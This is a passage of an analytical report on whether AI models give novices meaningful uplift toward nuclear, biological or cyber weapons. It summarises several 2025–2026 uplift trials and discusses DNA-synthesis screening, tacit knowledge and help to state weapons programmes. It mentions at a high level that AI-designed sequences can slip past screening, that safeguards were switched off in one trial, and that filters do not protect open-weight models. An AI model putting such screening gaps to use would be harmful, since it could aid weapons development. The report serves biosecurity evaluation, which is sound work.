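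A larger limitation is that the classifier protects only models that a company runs itself. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any filter.

### How the barriers differ in biology and cyberattack

Biological materials are much easier to obtain than nuclear ones. Companies sell custom-made DNA, and some laboratories have machines to make their own. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. Suppliers can screen orders, somewhat as exporters of nuclear equipment check their buyers. But screening has largely relied on resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design sequences that differ from them.

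A biological agent can also multiply, which removes much of the need for a large factory. A few grams of stolen uranium would be far too little for a bomb, but a tiny living sample could be enough for someone who knew how to grow it. Most of the remaining difficulty is in the laboratory work.

A cyberattack takes little more than a computer and an internet connection. It also takes no manual skill, so an AI model can do much of the work itself instead of teaching a person to do it.

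| | Nuclear | Biological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical requirements | Fissile material and, unless stolen, the industry to make it | A sample or custom-made DNA, and a laboratory | A computer and a connection |
| Largest barrier for a small group | Material | Practical skill | Technical skill and the target's defences |
| Where outsiders can intervene | Plants, stocks and exports | DNA orders and sample collections | Software repairs and access to capable models |
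| What AI can do without human hands | Calculate and advise | Design and plan, and run some laboratory robots | Potentially carry out the attack |

The table simplifies the biological case. Aum seems to have failed partly because it lacked a suitable strain, which is a material barrier, though custom-made DNA is far easier to buy now than in the early 1990s.

### Trials with novices

AI models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether people with no experience could use such models to succeed in a real laboratory.

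The largest public trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher.

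Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

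Few people expected this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good records, whose average predictions were 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

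On computer-based tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best out of them.

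In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write hypothetical attack plans, with or without help from a then-unreleased Amazon model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which writers had used AI. They judged between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions, depending on the field, to be as good as an expert's. But only the radiological plans, which involved spreading radioactive material, improved enough to meet the study's threshold for a meaningful gain. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the gain fell below that threshold.

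Amazon's researchers also treated obtaining nuclear material as the crucial step. In the nuclear part of their study, participants planned how to acquire and smuggle material, not how to build a bomb. The researchers found no meaningful gain in these plans, but scoring a written plan cannot establish whether it would get past real guards.

Reflection, which develops open-weight models, describes a smaller planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial compared the company's model with China's Kimi K3, and Reflection concluded in November that neither gives novices material help with biological weapons. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial had few participants, an extreme outlier and no laboratory work. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

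*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. AI made no significant difference to most attempts at a complete attack, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical training. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

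| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang | Novices, compared with experts on some tasks | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans in four fields | Material gain only in radiological plans, before Amazon's changes |
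| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Cyberattack exercises | Mostly no significant gain for complete attacks |

The laboratory and cyber trials used models from 2025, and later models are much more capable. The improvement matters most for cyberattack, where a better model can do more of the novice's work. A person in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, so better advice may improve the results more slowly.

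### Whether AI can pass on tacit knowledge

*Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who do physical work in laboratories and the field, argues that a text-based model's training data cannot include tacit knowledge, because that knowledge is not written down. The Cambridge trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to find it less useful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

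The same trial suggests that some of this knowledge is less tacit than experts believed. The researchers expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, evidently because enough instruction had been written down or filmed. A model could gather such scattered material, and many models can now examine a photograph of a failed experiment, though 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

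According to a dissenting analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, and current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. A novice needs accurate guidance to succeed, but the Cambridge trial suggests that it may not be enough. The analysis would be more convincing if novices had followed the guidance in a laboratory, using a harmless virus.

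Automation may remove the need to learn hands-on skills. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot correctly assembled pieces of DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A small group would still need the robot and someone able to keep it working.

### Helping a state's engineers

The people in these trials resemble a terrorist group more than a government, since a government with a weapons programme already has specialists. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain less from AI in relative terms but more in absolute terms, because they can combine even a modest improvement with trained staff and advanced equipment. That seems plausible for nuclear weapons too, where building and running plants has usually been the slow part.

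AI would probably have helped some past weapons programmes more than others. Pakistan's engineers had to find faults in incomplete centrifuge drawings, and a capable assistant might have saved them time. Libya needed people to install and maintain equipment, and AI advice would not have made its electricity supply reliable or brought absent scientists to work. In Iraq, Mahdi Obeidi was afraid to give Hussein Kamel an honest forecast, and a more accurate forecast would not have removed that fear.

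Asking for help can also expose a programme. Iraq's managers said they avoided foreign specialists for that reason, and questions to an American company's model could attract attention too. An open-weight model running on a government's own computers removes that risk, but the government's engineers would still need a plant and would probably have to buy some equipment abroad.

None of the trials measures this kind of help, because they test individuals on short tasks, not an organisation that has to keep a factory running for years. Researchers could study it safely in ordinary industry. They could give AI to some new chemical plants or precision workshops in countries with few experienced engineers, withhold it from similar ones, and compare how long each takes to reach steady production and how often it has to call in foreign specialists. If the plants with AI started up much sooner and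 managed without the specialists, governments would have reason to shorten their estimates of how long a weapons programme takes. Higher scores on written tests would be much weaker evidence, since the virology scores did not predict results in the Cambridge laboratory.
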